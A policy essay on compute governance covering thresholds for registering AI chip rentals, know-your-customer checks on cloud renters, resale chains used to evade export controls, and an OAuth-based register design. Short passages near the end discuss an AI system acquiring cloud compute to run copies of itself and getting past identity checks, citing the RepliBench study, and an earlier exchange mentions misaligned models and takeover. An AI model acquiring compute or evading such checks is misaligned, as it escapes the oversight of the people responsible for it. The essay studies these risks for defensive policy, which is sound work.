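The provider can ask the customer what the chips are for, or infer it from signals such as power draw and network traffic. Ansari cites classifiers that used such signals to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested them on customers who disguise their work. Asking is easier, but Ansari points out that the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to verify the compute figures that developers report. An estimate of training compute is more useful as information in the record than as the test for whether to record a rental.

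### Counting money

A threshold in dollars could be applied using invoices, which every arm's-length rental produces and auditors know how to check. It would also cover a new type of chip before anyone had worked out how to weight it. But it would be unstable, because rental prices change far more than the hardware does.

Tunguz (2026), an investor's blog post, reported that the price of a B200 rose from $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 to $4.95 six weeks later. At those prices, the cost of a run of 10^25 operations would have risen from $7 million to $15 million, so a $10 million threshold would have covered it in April but not in March. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives $2.70 to $3.40 an hour for one-year H100 contracts in the first half of 2023 and $1.45 to $1.95 in October 2025. A renter could therefore have bought nearly twice as many chip-hours under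 a fixed dollar limit in October 2025 as in early 2023. By March 2026 the price had risen again to $2.35.

Even on a single day, the price depends on the chip and on how the price is measured. The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100 but has more and faster memory, and it rented for $6.88 an hour on 28 November, more than twice the H100's price. In mid-October, completed H100 rentals averaged $2.74 an hour on one index, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The two series cover different samples, but the choice between them matters. A regulator converting a $10 million bill into chip-hours would get 2.8 million at the advertised price and 3.6 million at the transaction price. When Google supplies computing to its own laboratory, there may be no market price to use.

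Payments are still useful for checking a record. If a customer paid $20 million but the provider reported only 500,000 H100 chip-hours, which would normally cost far less, somebody should check what else the customer bought.

A workable rule would probably combine the first two measures. For example, to record large clusters early, a provider could file a full record as soon as a renter holds more than 12,000,000 TPP, a measure that some data centres abroad must already calculate for certain customers. To catch smaller clusters that run for a long time, it could also file one when a renter uses more than 700,000 H100-equivalent chip-hours in any 90 days. That is about 10^24 operations, or 324 H100s running for the full 90 days, and would cost roughly $2 million.

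### What a renter can get at short notice

Whether a register needs to follow hourly rentals closely depends on how many chips a renter can get that way, and in the spring of 2026 renters could get very few. SemiAnalysis found that on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of GPU. When the firm looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half of the providers it asked had nothing left, and some large specialist clouds had stopped renting out single servers. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Even a renter who found 64 H100s and kept them for 90 days would have performed only 2 × 10^23 operations, a fiftieth of a 10^25 run.

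By late November the shortage had eased. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI*, reported that Anthropic was handing back chips and that SpaceX had cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 an hour to about $11. Tighter US controls on Chinese renters may free up more chips. But the surplus had not reached every part of the market, since H100 and H200 prices in the EconoTimes series rose in the same week.

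The maximum number of chips that a new customer could rent by the hour is uncertain. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* links to an Amazon page that advertises "scaling up to 20,000 H100 or H200 GPUs". That is how large a cluster Amazon can connect, which may be more than a new customer could start with a credit card. If somebody reserved all 20,000, a training run on them would pass 10^25 operations in 15 days and 10^26 in 146 days.

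Leading models need more than that. Epoch AI has estimated that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train. Training it in 90 days would take about 71,000 B200s. Ansari reports that the largest runs have historically doubled in size about every six months. If that pace has held since Grok 4, the largest runs of late 2026 would be around seven times its size. SemiAnalysis reports that AI laboratories sign four- and five-year contracts for clusters of roughly 24,000 to 48,000 GB300s, the Blackwell chips in Nvidia's largest systems. If each chip trains at the speed of a B200, the smallest of these clusters could perform 10^26 operations in about 54 days and the largest in about 27.

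Ordinary hourly rental therefore can't support a frontier training run, but short contracts can. Anthropic's $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026 would buy about 320 million Blackwell chip-hours even at $15.50 each, enough for about 10^27 operations if all of it went to training. Companies negotiate for capacity on this scale. Egan and Heim note that orders worth tens of millions of dollars normally go through a provider's sales staff, so the provider already knows about them. It can file a record of each order by hand.

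Runs between 10^24 and 10^25 operations are harder to track. A run at the top of this range needs about 1,430 B200s for 90 days, and one at the bottom needs a tenth of that. When supply is plentiful, a renter might assemble even the larger amount from short reservations. A register meant to cover this range therefore has to handle rentals that start and stop automatically.

### Dangerous work that needs little compute

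All of these thresholds assume that danger grows with the size of the run. A commenter on Jones's post wrote that the proposal looked solid and would help if most of the danger came from big data centres and large training runs, but doubted that it does.

Jones replied that individuals probably won't be able to train models with advanced misalignment, meaning capable models that pursue goals their makers didn't intend, before large companies do. Jones thought they disagreed because the commenter expected somebody to discover a big gain in algorithmic efficiency that would let small groups leap ahead, and Jones didn't. But Jones conceded that someone could fine-tune a model for catastrophic misuse, and that an individual might set off what Jones called an "incompetent takeover". Jones wrote that compute governance probably handles neither danger well, except perhaps by stopping large companies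 from releasing model weights that individuals can fine-tune.

The arithmetic supports the concession. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data, and training takes about six operations per parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) for each token, or fragment of a word. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on a billion tokens therefore takes

6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^9 ≈ 4 × 10^20 operations.

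This is about 300 H100 chip-hours, which cost less than $900 at November prices. A renter with 64 chips would finish in five hours. Any threshold low enough to catch this would also catch many ordinary customers.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by making attempts and receiving scores for them, can also add a lot of ability for little compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained R1-Zero, a reasoning model, on 512 H800s for about 198 hours. The H800 matches the H100's speed in this kind of arithmetic, so the job took about 100,000 H100-equivalent chip-hours. R1-Zero started from an earlier model, V3, whose training took 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s. If DeepSeek had rented these chips, V3's training would have met both conditions in the combined rule above, but the reinforcement learning would have met neither. During reinforcement learning, chips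 also spend much of their time generating attempts, which looks much like serving users, so a provider could mistake one for the other.

Egan and Heim accept that small models can be dangerous, such as tools for biochemical design. They would leave these to other safeguards, since a threshold that covered every model would burden the industry and collect too much information to be useful. This is reasonable, but it depends on those safeguards existing. The register shows who trained a base model, but once the developer publishes the weights, anyone can download them and modify the model on a cluster too small to record.

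Better methods weaken the threshold more gradually. If they cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about two years, and in under three and a half years 758 H100s could train it in 90 days. The large developer would still normally reach that ability first, and its record would give governments that much warning of what smaller groups could soon do. If Jones is wrong about a sudden leap in efficiency, the warning could shrink to almost nothing. Jones allows for this by proposing that the body in charge keep asking whether compute is still worth tracking.

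### Raising and lowering the threshold

Egan and Heim want government and industry to review the threshold regularly. They say that more efficient training would justify lowering it, because less compute would then produce an equally dangerous model, while better regulation or a society better able to cope with AI would justify raising it.

The EU AI Act's threshold has stayed at 10^25 operations, so it covers more models every year as training runs grow. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues have recommended raising it to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically. The Act allows the threshold to be changed but contains no formula for doing so.

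A regulator who wants to follow the few most advanced developers has to raise the threshold as their runs grow, while one who wants to know about every model with some fixed dangerous ability has to lower it as methods improve. Two thresholds can serve both aims. The register could use a low one for recording rentals, and governments could attach safety tests or other heavy duties to a higher one. Egan and Heim proposed something similar for identity checks, with light checks for all cloud customers and a full investigation for those above the frontier threshold.

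Revisions to the threshold need a timetable, since providers have to change their billing software and renters have to know whether their rentals will be recorded. The register's operator could publish a new threshold once a year, with a few months' notice, and retain the power to revise it sooner after a sudden advance. When the threshold is lowered, providers would also have to report rentals already under way that now exceed it. The weights for different chips need updating more often than the threshold, because manufacturers release new chips every year and some will design them to score low on whatever the rule measures.

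### When older chips can drop out

Jones suggests that the register could drop old generations of chips once they are obsolete for advanced work. Jones also gives arguments for and against including chips when it is unclear whether they belong on the register. Including them widens coverage, and removing a chip later is easier than tracing one that was never listed. Leaving them out reduces the burden on companies, which could make companies more willing to support the register.

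A chip's age alone is a poor guide to whether it is obsolete. In early 2026, more than three years after the H100's launch, some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the price they had agreed two or three years earlier, and some renewals ran to 2028. SemiAnalysis explains that H100s could still give the best value for training. The firm also publishes an hourly rental index for the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020. An A100 has a little under a third of the H100's 16-bit speed, so about 10,300 of them could complete a 10^25 FLOP training run in 90 days.

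It would be better to drop an older chip model from the register only if one renter, using the largest cluster of those chips at any provider for a full year, would still fall well below the threshold. The A100 would then stay on the register for as long as any provider had about 2,500 of them in one cluster, if the threshold is 10^25 operations, or about 250 if it is 10^24.

Keeping old chips on the list adds little burden if the threshold accounts for their speed. A renter needs 758 H100s to reach 12,000,000 TPP but about 2,400 A100s, so most people who rent older hardware would fall below the threshold even without an exemption.

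## Establishing who the renter is

Once a rental is large enough to record, the provider has to identify the renter correctly. A signed contract and a paid invoice show that somebody will pay for the chips, but not who will use them or who controls the paying company.

Suppose a company registered in Singapore asks a Malaysian provider for 1,000 H100s for 90 days. The rental costs about $6.4 million at the November 2026 price, and the chips could perform about 3 × 10^24 operations in that time. Their combined TPP of 15.8 million is above the US limit, so the provider also has to know whether the company has a Chinese parent. The table lists the checks in the order the provider would make them.

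| Check | Evidence that would normally suffice | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal name and registration | Current extract from the company register, with the registration number | The registry |
| Authority of the person signing | Board resolution or power of attorney, and the signer's identity document | The company, confirmed by a director |
| Beneficial owners | Ownership chart that ends in named individuals, with share registers and identity documents | The company, its bank, some registries |
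| Ultimate parent and headquarters | Audited group accounts; proof of where senior managers work | The parent company, its auditor |
| Sanctions and export lists | Search of current lists for the company, its owners and its directors | Governments publish the lists; the provider searches them |
| Purpose | Signed statement of the planned work that fits the hardware ordered | The renter |
| Repeat check | New confirmation after a change of owner, size or use | The renter, prompted by the provider's billing system |

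### The company and the person who signs

The provider should get the company's details from the official register, because a customer can alter a certificate before sending it. Egan and Heim would also have the provider collect the company's legal form, registered office, tax number and governing documents, and the names of its directors and senior managers.

A company's registration number identifies it more reliably than its name does. In November 2026 the US government restricted exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company in the AI computing business. The official notice lists "7Road International" as another name for both Megaspeed and a Thai company, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). A rental record with only that name wouldn't show which of the two had rented the chips.

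An entry in a register proves that a company exists but not that it has staff, an office or any AI business. If the Singapore company is two months old and wants to spend $6.4 million, the provider should ask where the money comes from. Egan and Heim treat unclear funding as a warning sign and suggest that a customer who can't explain its funding could lose access.

Someone can also order chips in the name of a real company without its knowledge. To rule this out, the provider can call a director on a number it found independently of the order. A video call is no longer good evidence by itself. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated imitations of the company's finance chief and other colleagues.

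### Owners, parents and headquarters

Egan and Heim count someone as a beneficial owner if they have substantial control or a holding of at least 25%, the same test as in the 2024 federal proposal. The provider would record each owner's full name and aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and government identity number.

The definition needs both parts. If someone divides a company among five relatives with 20% each, nobody reaches 25%, but the person who tells the relatives what to do still has substantial control. A share register wouldn't show this, so the provider has to rely on a signed declaration from the company and on anyone who has already examined its finances, such as its bank.

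Egan and Heim expected this information to be easy to get, partly because companies registered in the United States were due to start reporting their owners to the Treasury in January 2024. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. Britain's registry, by contrast, has required new directors and major owners to prove their identities since November 2025. The value of an official extract therefore depends on the country it comes from.

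The ultimate parent is the company at the top of the ownership chain. Suppose a Cayman Islands company owns all of the Singapore renter, and a Shanghai company owns 70% of the Cayman company. The Singapore register shows only the Cayman owner, and the Cayman Islands don't publish lists of shareholders. Group accounts can reveal the Shanghai parent, since a parent normally has to include the subsidiaries it controls and an outside auditor checks the accounts. If the group publishes no accounts, the provider can ask for a signed statement from the group's auditor or law firm.

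A company may have its headquarters somewhere other than where it is registered. Evidence of the headquarters' location includes where the chief executive works and where the board meets. The location is hard to determine when a company moves its official headquarters from Beijing to Singapore but most of its managers stay behind, so the provider should record the evidence as well as its conclusion. Morrison Foerster point out that a parent company in Hong Kong counts as Chinese under the US rule.

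### Sanctions and export lists

The provider next searches official lists for the company, its parent companies, its directors and its beneficial owners. Egan and Heim name two American lists: the Treasury's list of sanctioned people and organisations, and the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations on it. Software can search both in seconds. Birth dates and registration numbers help distinguish a sanctioned person or company from another with the same name.

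A clean result means only that the names the provider searched for aren't on the lists. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by listed organisations, a standard it took from the Treasury, according to its Federal Register notice (2025). It suspended the change that November, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension through 10 January 2027. Until then, a listed company's restrictions don't automatically apply to its unlisted subsidiaries.

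The companies that the bureau listed alongside Megaspeed include Apex Enterprise Solutions in Singapore. Press reports identify Apex as a subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, but Bot Mutiny found that the official notice names no parent company. To find out whether a customer belongs to the same group as Apex, a provider therefore has to trace the ownership of both.

### What the chips are for, and when to ask again

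Only the renter can give a full account of what it plans to do. Egan and Heim ask for a high-level overview of these plans and admit that the provider may be unable to verify it. Some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to see the customer's data.

A customer's stated purpose should be specific enough to compare with the order. "AI development" would fit almost any order, whereas "training a speech model from March to May" gives the provider a workload and dates to check. Heim and Egan (2023) explain in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* that large training runs need many closely connected chips, while a company that serves a finished model can spread copies of it over several sites. If a customer says it will run a chatbot but orders one large, tightly connected cluster, the provider should ask why.

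The answers can become out of date during a rental. If a Shanghai company buys the Singapore renter in the second month, the same staff may keep using the same chips, but the rental may now need a US licence. The contract should therefore require the renter to report a change of ownership. Egan and Heim propose that the provider recheck a renter that buys more compute than its project seems to need, or whose usage no longer fits its stated purpose. The provider can repeat the list search automatically whenever a government updates a list.

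### Egan and Heim's scheme

Egan and Heim combined most of these checks in a know-your-customer (KYC) scheme modelled on US rules against money laundering. It would apply to customers whose total compute reached the scale of the largest models of 2023, such as GPT-4, and would include the warnings and cut-off described above. Later that year, in a comment to the Bureau of Industry and Security, they supported the Biden order's figure of 10^26 operations as the initial threshold.

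A provider would have to identify each customer above the threshold, verify the details against government registries and keep records of whom it had supplied or refused. It would also have to look for organisations posing as several customers. If a renter planned to rent the chips to other companies, the provider would investigate those companies.

The provider would report any customer that matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Egan and Heim suggest that the profile might include:

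- presence on a sanctions or export list
- owners, directors or board members with significant ties to a country of concern
- internet addresses in such a country, or large flows of data to or from it
- unclear sources of money
- a request for far more compute than today's leading models typically need

Some of these criteria are broad. A French company with a research partner in Beijing and large data transfers to China could match two of them without doing anything wrong. A report would not by itself end the rental, but the government could direct the provider to pause or stop service to a customer that had broken the rules.

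A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme. It would set the threshold and the profile in consultation with industry, and draw on staff who already handle export controls, technical standards and financial crime. Because there would be so few customers, it could also investigate some of them itself and make spot checks. Egan and Heim suggest rewarding employees who report violations, and eventually creating an international body like the one that sets standards against money laundering.

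They also want substantial penalties, and cite the history of American banking as support. Between 1972 and 1985, regulators didn't enforce a law requiring banks to report transactions, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000, though customers became more evasive.

Egan and Heim acknowledge several weaknesses in their scheme. A customer could split a project into pieces that each stay below the threshold, or hide its owners behind shell companies. Antitrust law may limit what competing providers can tell one another about suspicious customers. The government would know less about the technology than the companies it regulated, so it might not notice when a provider did its checks badly. If the United States acted alone, customers could move to providers in countries with weaker rules. American companies might also transfer their overseas data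 centres to foreign owners to escape the scheme.

They opposed a general ban on renting chips to Chinese customers, partly because providers can cut off a renter at any time. A ban would also send customers to suppliers that the US government can't observe. They preferred to bar named organisations first and add wider restrictions if a serious danger appeared. The November 2026 US rule instead identifies customers by their headquarters and ultimate parent, so it depends even more on good evidence of ownership.

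### Why few renters need the full check

Heim and Egan cite an estimate that financial companies in the United States and Canada spent $56.7 billion on compliance in 2022. Banking rules are expensive because they affect every customer and every transaction above $10,000. By contrast, Heim and Egan thought fewer than a dozen organisations trained models on the scale of 10^26 operations. Such a run cost at least $350 million at late-2023 prices. They also reported that anyone who wanted more than 512 AI chips usually had to negotiate with the provider.

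This argument is strongest at their high threshold. Epoch AI's estimates, given earlier, imply that the world had roughly 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Even if all of them had been rented out, at most about 550 customers at once could each have held the 32,500 chips needed for a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days. At the US limit of 758 H100s, the maximum is about 24,000. The real numbers must be far lower because a few developers use a large share of the chips. Short rentals, however, allow more customers over the course of a year.

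A lower threshold therefore makes the full check routine for providers, though still a small task by banking standards. A few days of a compliance officer's time would add little to the cost of a $6.4 million order, but could cost more than a weekend's rental of eight chips.

Providers already investigate their largest customers to make sure they will be paid. Heim and Egan argue that a legal duty would still be useful, because some companies do only what the law strictly requires and a common scheme would give the government consistent reports. Checking whether a customer can pay is also different from checking whether the rental is legal. A wealthy parent company in Shanghai would make the Singapore renter a safer credit risk, but it could make the rental illegal without a licence.

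### How a resale chain hides the end user

All of these checks start with the company that signs the provider's contract, which may not be the company that uses the chips. Suppose a leasing company leases its 2,000 H100s to an operator in Malaysia. The operator rents them all to a reseller in Singapore, which rents 1,500 to a start-up and the other 500 to forty small customers. The start-up belongs to a Shanghai company, whose engineers log in with the start-up's passwords and train a model.

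The leasing company knows only the operator. The operator may have an excellent file on the reseller, but the operator's bills show one customer with 2,000 chips. Unless the reseller opens a separate account for each of its customers, the bills look the same whether 1,500 chips are working on one model or on hundreds of small jobs. The reseller knows the start-up's name but may never have asked who owns it. The Shanghai engineers are in no company's customer file because their only contract is with their employer. The 1,500 chips have a combined TPP of 23.7 million, almost twice the US limit, but the operator's records show only a Singaporean customer.

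The chain ends with whoever decides what runs on the chips. If the start-up used them to offer a chatbot to the public, the people typing questions into it wouldn't be end users in this sense, since they couldn't run their own programs. Heim and colleagues make the same distinction when they exclude services that offer only ready-made models.

One remedy is a clause in the operator's contract that forbids the reseller from renting the chips to others without permission, or requires it to check its customers, keep the evidence and put the same terms in its own contracts. Companies can do this without waiting for a new law, and the clause works across borders. But the operator has to enforce it, usually against a customer whose payments it wants to keep. The operator also can't demand documents from the start-up, because the two have no contract with each other.

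Under pass-through reporting, the reseller has to report the start-up's identity up the chain. The US conditions for H200 exports to China rely on this method, and their weakness is that each company repeats what the next one told it. Resellers also have reason to object, because an operator that learns their customers' names can offer those customers a lower price. Resellers could avoid this by reporting directly to the register. Each of the reseller's entries would refer to the operator's entry for the same chips, and the register could compare the totals. If the reseller rented 2,000 chips from the operator and reported customers for only 1,400, it would have to explain the other 600.

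Provider liability makes the operator answerable if a barred user gains access to its chips. The November 2026 US rule already does this to some extent, since an operator that supplies a reseller may need a licence because of the reseller's customers. An operator that could lose its supply of chips has a strong reason to investigate. But liability regardless of fault would encourage operators to refuse small resellers and honest customers from certain countries. If operators are liable only for what they knew or should have known, a reseller that lies convincingly can still give barred users access.

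Pass-through reporting matters most for a register, because it is the only one of these remedies that provides the end user's name. Contract clauses give the operator a right to that information, and liability gives it a reason to insist on it. None of these remedies reliably detects the Shanghai engineers, since the start-up can truthfully report itself as the customer. The operator might notice logins from Shanghai or large data transfers to China, but the engineers can disguise their location or travel to Singapore.

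### Chinese companies and overseas data centres

The Bureau of Industry and Security says the November 2026 rule is meant to stop companies from getting around US restrictions through data centres in third countries. Before then, a Chinese company could often lawfully rent chips abroad that it could not import, so many of the known cases involve no proven offence.

In November 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* traced one such chain. An American server company sold about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Indosat, an Indonesian telecom company, for about $100 million. Indosat had arranged to rent them to INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai. If each chip ran at the speed of a B200, together they could complete a training run of 10^25 operations in about 56 days. Indosat knew who its customer was, so a rental record could have shown the renter's real name without further investigation.

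The same newspaper had described a less open arrangement in June 2025. Four engineers from a Chinese company flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, to use about 300 rented servers with Nvidia chips. Their company had previously rented through a subsidiary in Singapore. When the Malaysian data centre asked it to use a local company, it registered one with three Malaysian directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. Anyone checking the renter's registration and directors would have found a Malaysian business, and would have had to trace the holding company's owners to find the link to China.

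Moonshot, a Chinese developer of large language models, reportedly depends on overseas data centres for part of its access to Nvidia chips. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say the company expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. The estimate suggests heavy dependence, but it doesn't show how many chips Moonshot rents or from whom.

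### What is known about Megaspeed

US officials have investigated Megaspeed since 2024, when the Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity while monitoring the chip trade. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company. The next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took charge of a criminal investigation. This account comes from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments (2026). 黃 (2026) pointed out in *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* that the statement announced no charges and gave no number of chips.

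Revell (2026) reported in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* that on 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List, which bars it from buying American-made semiconductors. Officials can still grant a licence, but they will refuse by default. The listing covers seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and the department cited a "significant risk" that they are or will become involved in diverting advanced chips to unauthorised users. Bot Mutiny notes that the department did not assert that a diversion had taken place.

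Whether Megaspeed sent chips to China is disputed. The company said in December 2025 that inspections by American officials, Malaysian officials and Nvidia had found "no evidence" of illegal transfers, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Nvidia has called the claims "thoroughly investigated and debunked". That is hard to reconcile with a criminal investigation that US officials still describe as open, though an investigation isn't proof of guilt. Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips. Singapore is separately investigating Megaspeed for corporate fraud and misleading its suppliers.

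The US government's handling of the case is also disputed. *The New York Times* reported that the Commerce Department halted its inquiry and passed it to the Justice Department after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted investigators and cited approval from senior Commerce officials. According to 黃, Commerce officials deny that the senior officials told investigators to share information with Nvidia or interfered in the inquiry.

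CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs. A count can show whether the chips are where they should be, but not who has used them, since somebody in Shanghai can train a model on a chip that stays in its rack in Malaysia. Investigators would need Megaspeed's contracts, customer accounts and login records to identify the end users. The joint statement names none of Megaspeed's customers.

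Much of the other enforcement concerns stolen or smuggled hardware. The joint statement reports seventeen defendants in six smuggling investigations, and Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* describes charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers. A register would show smuggled chips as missing from their owner's stock, but it would show a disguised rental as an ordinary entry under the wrong name.

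### False and borrowed identities

People can obtain shell companies without much scrutiny. In *Global Shell Games* (2012), Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested thousands of firms around the world that set up companies for clients. In nearly half of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% it asked for no identity documents at all. Some countries have since tightened their rules, but the result shows why a certificate of incorporation is weak evidence of who is behind a company.

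To rent enough H100s for a training run of 10^26 operations, a shell company would need about $207 million, a bank willing to move the money and engineers able to discuss the cluster with the provider's staff. These leave more evidence of who the renter is than the company's registration does. Smaller rentals are harder to police because a new company with a few million dollars can look just like an ordinary start-up.

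A stolen account belongs to a real customer whose identity was checked correctly, so checking the documents again won't expose the thief. Google reported in 2021 that attackers had mined cryptocurrency on 86% of the 50 compromised cloud accounts it examined, which shows that thieves want other people's computing power. But a thief who started 1,000 H100s would add about $71,000 a day to the victim's bill and would need 292 days to reach 10^25 operations. The victim or the provider would almost certainly notice before then. Stolen accounts are a more serious danger for short jobs, such as fine-tuning an existing model.

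AI has made forged documents cheaper to produce. Entrust, a company that sells identity checks, reported that digital forgeries made up 57% of the document fraud it detected in 2024, and that their number had risen 244% in a year. The company profits from concern about forgery, and its figures leave out the forgeries it missed. A provider can protect itself by relying less on documents the customer sends, for example by checking the company registry, which will still have the original entry if a forger has changed the name on a scanned certificate.

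Software agents raise a different problem, because the party opening the account may not be a person. Many companies now let agents start and stop rented machines, which is harmless if the company owns the account and is responsible for it. Egan and Heim were concerned about an AI system that acquires compute for itself, for example to run more copies of itself. They want providers to make sure that every customer is a legitimate legal entity.

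In *RepliBench* (Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK's AI Security Institute found that models could start machines at cloud providers but struggled to pass identity checks. The study is more than a year and a half old, and agents have become far more capable since, so providers shouldn't count on that weakness lasting. Independently contacting a named company officer gives better protection than any test of whether the applicant seems human. An agent could still get past this check if a person let it use their company, or if it took over the account of a customer that had already passed.

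## Recording hourly rentals through the renter's own account

After checking a customer's identity, a provider still has to record each rental in the register. A customer who rents by the hour may start a cluster on Monday, extend it on Tuesday and shut it down on Wednesday, so these records have to come from the provider's billing software.

In one possible implementation suggested in Jones's OHGOOD proposal, the renter would have an account at the register and would let the provider write rentals to it through an "OAuth-like process". OAuth is the standard that lets people give one service access to their account at another, for example so that a travel app can add flights to their online calendar. Jones gives the idea one sentence. The fuller design here is a reconstruction based on the OAuth standards and on public services that use them.

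### OAuth's four roles

Without OAuth, the traveller would have to give the app their calendar password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with this: the app has to store the password, it can use everything in the account, and the traveller can shut it out only by changing the password, which also shuts out every other app. OAuth replaces the password with a token, a string of characters that stands for a limited permission.

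The standard defines four roles, which Hardt illustrates with a person who wants a printing service to print photos from a photo-sharing site.

| Role in OAuth | Hardt's example | Rental register |
|---|---|---|
| Resource owner, who can grant access | The person with the photos | The renter |
| Client, which asks for access | The printing service | The provider |
| Authorization server, which signs the owner in and issues tokens | A server that the photo site trusts | The register's permission service |
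| Resource server, which holds the data | The photo site | The register's database |

The register fills two of the OAuth roles, which the standard allows. The provider is the "client" in OAuth because its software asks for access, even though the renter is the provider's client in the ordinary business sense.

A reseller needs its own account, which its supplier writes to, and permission to write to its customers' accounts. The register should assign the identifiers for both. Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues warn in *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* that if a client chooses its own identifier, it could pick an account owner's, and a server might then treat the client as that owner.

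Someone who uses OAuth to let a printing service access their photos wants the prints, but a renter gains little from a rental record and may prefer that nobody writes one. Most of the difficulties with Jones's suggestion arise because OAuth protects account owners from outside services, while the register is meant to inform other people about the account owner.

### Linking the two accounts

The provider and the renter would go through these steps once, before the first rental that needs a full record:

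1. The renter opens an account at the register, which checks its identity. Jones wants the check at this point so that nobody has to repeat it for every transaction.
2. The provider registers its software with the register and receives its own credentials.
3. When the renter places an order, the provider sends the renter's browser to the register with a description of the permission it wants.
4. The renter signs in at the register, so the provider never sees the password, and approves or refuses the request.
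5. If the renter approves, the register sends the browser back to the provider with a one-time code. The provider's server exchanges the code for a token, using its own credentials. Hardt recommends that the code expire within ten minutes.

Companies House, the official register of British companies, already accepts filings from private software in this way. According to *Authenticating Web Server Apps with OAuth 2.0*, the user signs in, enters the company's authentication code if the permission is for a particular company, and grants the software access. This is the closest precedent for Jones's idea, because it lets outside software change a public register on a company's behalf.

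Britain's tax authority, HMRC, shows that such a system can work for a whole country. HMRC's *User-restricted endpoints* explains that taxpayers sign in with HMRC, choose what their software may do, and never give the software their passwords. HMRC reports that about 90% of returns in 2024 to 2025 came through other companies' software.

HMRC also checks the software companies. Its *Terms of use* asks each one to name a responsible person and show that it is officially registered before it gets live credentials, and HMRC can withdraw access later. A rental register would need a similar check, because anyone with a provider's credentials could ask renters for permission to write to their accounts. The provider would need only one set of credentials for all its customers. HMRC's *Development practices* tells software companies to register a single application and use tokens to keep their customers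 apart.

Most customers would never need an account because they rent too little. A provider should ask for the link well before a customer reaches the threshold, perhaps at the 50% mark where Egan and Heim propose a first warning. If it waited until the customer crossed the threshold, it would have to choose between shutting down a running job and letting an unlinked rental continue.

### What the provider may do with its token

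Early OAuth permissions were broad labels, such as read access to a profile. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, added a way to make them precise. In one of their examples, the permission covers a transfer of 45 euros to a particular merchant and nothing else. A provider's permission at the register could specify:

- the renter's account number
- the actions allowed, which are to create, update and close rental records
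- the records concerned, which are only those that this provider created
- the date on which the permission expires

With this permission, the provider could not see what the renter hires from other providers. Renters would care about that because a provider that knew how many chips a customer rented from a rival, and when that rental would end, could use the information when negotiating prices.

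Companies House limits its permissions in a similar way. It says that software that changes a company's registered address needs a permission specifying both the company's number and that type of change. The software couldn't use that permission to change another company's address.

In Lodderstedt and colleagues' scheme, the owner can also fill in part of the permission while approving it, for example by choosing which of several bank accounts it covers. A corporate group with accounts for three subsidiaries could use this step to select the subsidiary that signed the rental contract. The register would have to reject any request containing fields it did not recognise, so that a provider couldn't add a power that the approval screen did not explain.

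The provider would normally receive two tokens. It would send the access token with each record, but that token would expire after a few hours. The refresh token would last longer and let the provider get new access tokens without asking the renter again. For a two-day rental, the provider might use three access tokens, one each to record the start, an extension and the end, without the renter doing anything at the register.

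### A record from start to finish

Suppose a start-up has 600 H100s under a long contract. At 09:00 on Monday 2 November 2026, it rents 256 more from the same provider for 36 hours. It now holds 856 H100s with a combined TPP of about 13.6 million. The combined rule suggested earlier sets a threshold of 12 million TPP, so the provider has to file a full record.

Some fields stay the same throughout the rental:

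- the record's number
- the account numbers of the provider and the renter
- the permission under which the provider wrote the record
- the chip model and quantity, here 256 H100s
- the data centre
- the start time
- for a reseller, the number of its supplier's record for the same chips

On Tuesday afternoon the start-up asks for 12 more hours. The remaining fields change as follows.

| Field | Start, Monday 09:00 | Extension, Tuesday 15:00 | End, Wednesday 09:00 |
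|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Status | Open | Open, extended by 12 hours | Closed |
| Expected end | Tuesday 21:00 | Wednesday 09:00 | Wednesday 09:00 |
| Actual end | Unknown | Unknown | Wednesday 09:00 |
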